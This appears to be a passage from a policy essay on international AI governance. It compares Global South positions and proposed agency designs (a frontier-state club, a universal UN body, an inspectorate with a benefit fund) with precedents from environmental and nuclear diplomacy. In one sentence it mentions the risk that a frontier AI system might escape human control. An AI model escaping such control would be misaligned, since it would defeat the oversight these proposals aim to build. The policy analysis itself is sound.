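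The United States imposed these limits under its own laws, as the EU did with its carbon border charge. Staying out of a world AI body would therefore not protect a country from them. Joining would help only if the United States let the body review its licences.

Aid for AI might also come with conditions. A report by the UN Secretary-General suggests grants that depend on results agreed in advance and debt relief for countries that promise to invest in AI skills (Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*). These conditions are milder than a demand to rewrite a forest law, because they concern only what the money is for, but the debt proposal resembles the debt-for-nature swaps that many Southern governments disliked.

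The parallel with trade barriers is looser. In Bridgetown, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted something similar for small states, saying that a country buying an AI model should be able to cut it off in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". Here a developing country is the importer and wants to set the terms. Barbados buys too little to impose them alone, but a large group of countries might be able to.

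Developing countries could still lose exports. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting safety standards. Members could then ban imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. If governments applied this broadly, a factory in Bangladesh might lose customers because of the software it used to design its clothes. Its owners would probably see the ban as a repeat of the EU's deforestation rules.

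### Sharing computing power and models

Technology is an even harder subject in AI than it was in environmental talks. A patent has to describe the invention and eventually expires, but a company can keep a model secret indefinitely. The necessary equipment is also concentrated in two countries. According to the UN panel's figures, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite a forecast that training a prominent model will cost $1 billion by 2027.

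Open-weight models make access easier because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, run and adapt. Several of the leading ones are Chinese. A developing country could never get a wind turbine free in this way. However, running a large model for millions of people still takes many chips, and Okolo and Raji report that only 27 percent of people in low-income countries have internet access.

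The greater difficulty is that a powerful model can help people do harm. Widespread use of a safer refrigerant raised no such concern, but a model that helps design vaccines might also help someone make a dangerous virus, and nobody can take it back once it is published. Suppliers therefore have a legitimate safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to withhold some technology, and a developing country will often be unable to tell which reason applies.

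One compromise is to let researchers use a powerful model or a data centre remotely, under supervision. This might satisfy a university that wants to study crop diseases, but it would not satisfy the South Centre, which argues that access without the capability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion". The G77 similarly wants the capacity to shape the technology. A supplier can also end remote access at any time.

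Some governments are trying to reduce this dependence. Brazil's AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative aims to build models in local languages and charge for services in local currencies, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). These projects could bring benefits even if they don't match the work of frontier developers.

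### AI for development, and who owes what

The G77's statement on AI reads much like its statements on sustainable development. Poverty caused many of the environmental problems that the Founex experts discussed, but it does not cause the risk that a frontier system might escape human control. Building more data centres in poor countries would not reduce that risk and could spread it.

The link is much stronger for everyday harms. The UN panel has found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A country with trained staff could discover that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in a local language, which a developer in California might never notice. Okolo and Raji explain that the African Union's 2024 strategy also covers risks that Northern rules tend to treat as secondary, such as electronic waste and pressure on water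 supplies.

The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities seems to suit AI well, since a few countries create most of the frontier risk and have most of the money. Campaign groups from the South asked for the principle, along with publicly owned computing power for the world, in the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). The G77 and China did not mention the principle in Geneva, perhaps because China, which benefited from it in climate talks, would have heavy duties under it in AI.

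China said in Geneva that countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026)). Many developing countries would agree, but the principle also serves China's interest in selling them its products.

### Where would an AI body sit?

Nobody has yet fought over where to base an AI body the way governments fought over UNEP's headquarters. The Dialogue met in Geneva and will meet next in New York in May 2027. New York suits small states because nearly all of them have missions there. In April the G77 asked for travel support for delegates from developing countries, which is a more practical request than asking for a headquarters.

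WAICO's seat in Shanghai is almost the opposite of UNEP's in Nairobi. Rich countries let a poor one host UNEP, a weak body, in 1972, whereas one of the two leading AI powers founded WAICO in 2026 and chose one of its own cities to host it. The UN's planned network for AI training is a closer successor to Nairobi. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries have already nominated centres for it. Many countries could host a part of the network, though none would gain the standing that UNEP gave Kenya.

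This could change if governments created an agency with a large staff. African governments supported a stronger UNEP as long as it stayed in Nairobi, so an offer to put an AI agency in Africa might win some support there. But the agency might also have trouble hiring engineers, who can earn far more in San Francisco or Beijing.

### Why the South has less leverage

Brazil has less leverage in talks on frontier AI than in talks on tropical forests. Other countries cannot protect most of the Amazon without Brazil, but the United States and China can agree without it on limits that cover about nine-tenths of the computing power in the panel's figures. A few companies in those two countries also make most of the technical decisions. Chesterman argues that any plan for governing AI has to start from this distribution of power.

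Developing countries do have some things that AI companies want, but none gives them the control that owning a forest does:

- The Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and a good deal of its tantalum, a metal in many electronic parts. An export ban could raise prices, but it would take a long time to slow down AI.
- Companies want data in more languages. However, as with a virus's genetic sequence, a country loses its leverage once someone has copied the data.
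- India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria have hundreds of millions of actual or potential customers. Together they could demand better terms, but each can also make a separate deal.
- Smugglers can send chips through third countries. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exports and transit of advanced American AI chips, which shows how much export controls depend on help from other governments.

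Malaysia's example matters most for a body that deals with catastrophic risk. A small club of states might be able to limit the most dangerous AI alone today, but this would get harder as the technology became cheaper. If, for illustration, a dangerous model cost $1 billion to train this year and the cost halved every year, it would cost about $8 million after seven years. Companies or governments in most countries could then afford to train one, and a club that had not added members would not cover many of these developers.

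China and India had this kind of leverage in the ozone talks because they expected to build refrigerators that used CFCs. Developing countries could use the same argument for an early agreement on AI. It is less persuasive for now because frontier states can try to keep advanced chips from them, whereas nobody could stop China from making CFCs. If the chip controls fail or someone publishes a dangerous model, the argument becomes much stronger, but an agreement may then come too late to prevent harm.

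Legitimacy has practical value because national officials, such as a customs officer in Malaysia or a regulator in Kenya, have to enforce the rules against smuggled chips or a banned model. Governments that had no part in making the rules may give that work a low priority. Schoemaker observes that each club decides its own membership and gives outsiders no standing, and that the states with the least leverage defend the universal UN most strongly. Their preference makes sense, since the UN is one of the few places where they have a vote.

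### Proposals for an international AI agency

In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used precedents from trade, security and the environment to ask whether one international organization should govern AI. The two main advantages they saw were that a central organization might have more political weight and could make it easier for governments with few staff to participate. Like Biermann, they cited the burden of separate environmental agreements.

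Cihon, Maas and Kemp also warned that a central organization could be slow to create and hard to change. Strict rules would discourage countries from joining, while rules weak enough for everyone to accept might achieve little. With separate institutions, governments could shop around for the most favourable one, but the institutions might also learn to work together. They concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of problems could help, but that a badly designed one could be worse than keeping separate institutions.

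This was a careful use of the precedents, and the slowness they worried about is now a more serious problem. Governments took ten years to agree to give every country a seat in UNEP. Six years ago an AI agency might have had that long to settle its membership, but frontier AI now changes substantially within months.

Interest in an agency grew after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA to inspect the most powerful AI projects, and Guterres welcomed the idea the next month. That year Lewis Ho and colleagues set out four possible institutions: one to assess the science, one to set and monitor standards, one to widen access to advanced AI, and one to do safety research. The third comes closest to what developing countries want, but Ho and colleagues recognized that it might also spread dangerous technology.

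In 2024 the UN's advisory group proposed the scientific panel, the Dialogue, a training network and a fund, but chose not to recommend an agency. Chesterman, the group's principal researcher, writes that governments did not want anything more ambitious that year and lacked the money for it.

In his 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Maas seeks to improve the existing mix of institutions and offers no single blueprint. He also prefers rules that target what AI systems can do, not the techniques behind them. Chesterman mainly objects that Maas keeps writing about what "we" should do without explaining why the states and companies that hold the power would do it. Najam made much the same criticism of plans for a world environment organization. Chesterman adds that major institutions have usually followed a crisis, although he accepts that the ozone agreement shows faster action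 is possible.

The likely objections to an agency depend on its design. Governments have not negotiated over any of the three designs below, so the objections are inferences from the environmental record and from what governments said in 2026.

### A club of frontier states

Suppose the United States, China and a few others agreed to test every model above a certain level of capability, ban the most dangerous ones and control sales of the chips needed to build them. With so few members, the club could act faster than the UN.

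Most developing countries would probably object first to being excluded, and then to the rules. Wagner has already complained about standards that others write. The large emerging economies would have a more specific grievance, because limits on new frontier models would keep the present leaders ahead. India has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason. Chip controls would add to the suspicion that "safety" was a pretext for protecting American and Chinese companies from competition.

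But these countries would want different remedies. India would probably ask to join the club. A small state such as Barbados has no plans to build a frontier model and would gain from limits it did not have to pay for or enforce. It might accept the club if it could see test results and keep the right to cut off a dangerous system.

A club could form despite Southern objections, but the United States and China would first have to accept limits on each other, which is a far bigger obstacle. The objections would matter more once the club existed, because it would need other countries to report smuggled chips and enforce bans. The club could reduce these objections by publishing clear conditions for joining, inviting observers, and promising not to restrict models that had passed its tests.

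### A universal UN body

Southern countries would object least to an AI body in which every country had a seat, and their complaints would then be mainly about money. If the body depended on voluntary contributions, as the proposed fund would, donors could pay for the safety work they valued and neglect training programs. Small delegations would also want help with staff and travel.

Many governments would also resist outside scrutiny. Schoemaker recommends that governments review one another's digital policies. Such reviews have changed behaviour in other fields, even though they carried no penalties. China refused to let a UN body monitor its environmental policies, and it would have stronger reasons to refuse in AI, which it uses for policing and defence. Other governments might worry about a review of how they use AI to watch their own citizens.

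The strongest objections would come from states with frontier AI developers. If each country had one vote, governments without such developers could make the rules for those that have them. The United States has rejected much weaker arrangements. If decisions required consensus instead, any country could hold up a limit on dangerous models. The UN body would also be unlikely to get emergency powers, since governments refused even to let the Secretary-General start an Emergency Platform on his own authority.

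A universal body would therefore probably do best at work that few governments oppose. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested agreeing by 2027 on basic matters such as shared terms and comparable risk categories, and Chatham House would add common reports of incidents. These measures would help a ministry with three AI specialists, but they would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model. Chatham House says the Dialogue "cannot impose binding constraints on the US or China". If governments kept putting training first, the body might neglect frontier risks as the Commission on Sustainable Development neglected economic policy.

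### An inspectorate with a benefit fund

The third design would copy the nuclear bargain by combining inspections with practical help. Inspectors would check large data centres and frontier models, and a fund would pay for computing power, training and local testing in developing countries.

At first, a global body for AI risks would share the burdens of inspection much more fairly than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. AI inspectors would spend most of their time in the United States and China, where most of the large computers are. Malawi would have almost nothing to inspect and could receive help immediately.

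The burden of inspection would shift towards the South over time. As dangerous models became cheaper to train, inspectors would have to check smaller data centres, including new ones in India, Brazil and the Gulf states. Those governments might fear that inspectors would steal commercial secrets or that the rules would slow them down just as they were catching up. They would have reason to ask for the fund to grow along with the inspections.

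Developing countries would probably also ask for several protections that they have sought or won elsewhere:

- Donors name a sum before anyone accepts inspections.
- Compulsory dues pay for both the inspectors and the fund.
- Inspections and payments start on the same day, as the pandemic agreement requires for its exchange of pathogens and vaccines.
- A double majority of donors and recipients controls the fund.

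Companies could supply part of the money, as vaccine makers do under the influenza framework. Guterres has pointed out that $3 billion is less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue. A small compulsory levy on frontier developers could raise that much every year, so the fund would not have to depend on aid budgets. The companies' governments would have to collect the levy.

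The two halves of the bargain, the fund and the inspections, could still conflict. If the fund gave away advanced chips or powerful models, inspectors would have more to inspect. It could instead offer training, money for testing and supervised access to computers, but many G77 members would see that as continued dependence. They might accept supervised access for the few most dangerous models if they could freely run and adapt the rest.

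This design offers the South more than the other two designs do, but it also requires more of the frontier states. The United States and China would have to let foreign inspectors into their companies' data centres and help fund countries that might one day compete with them.
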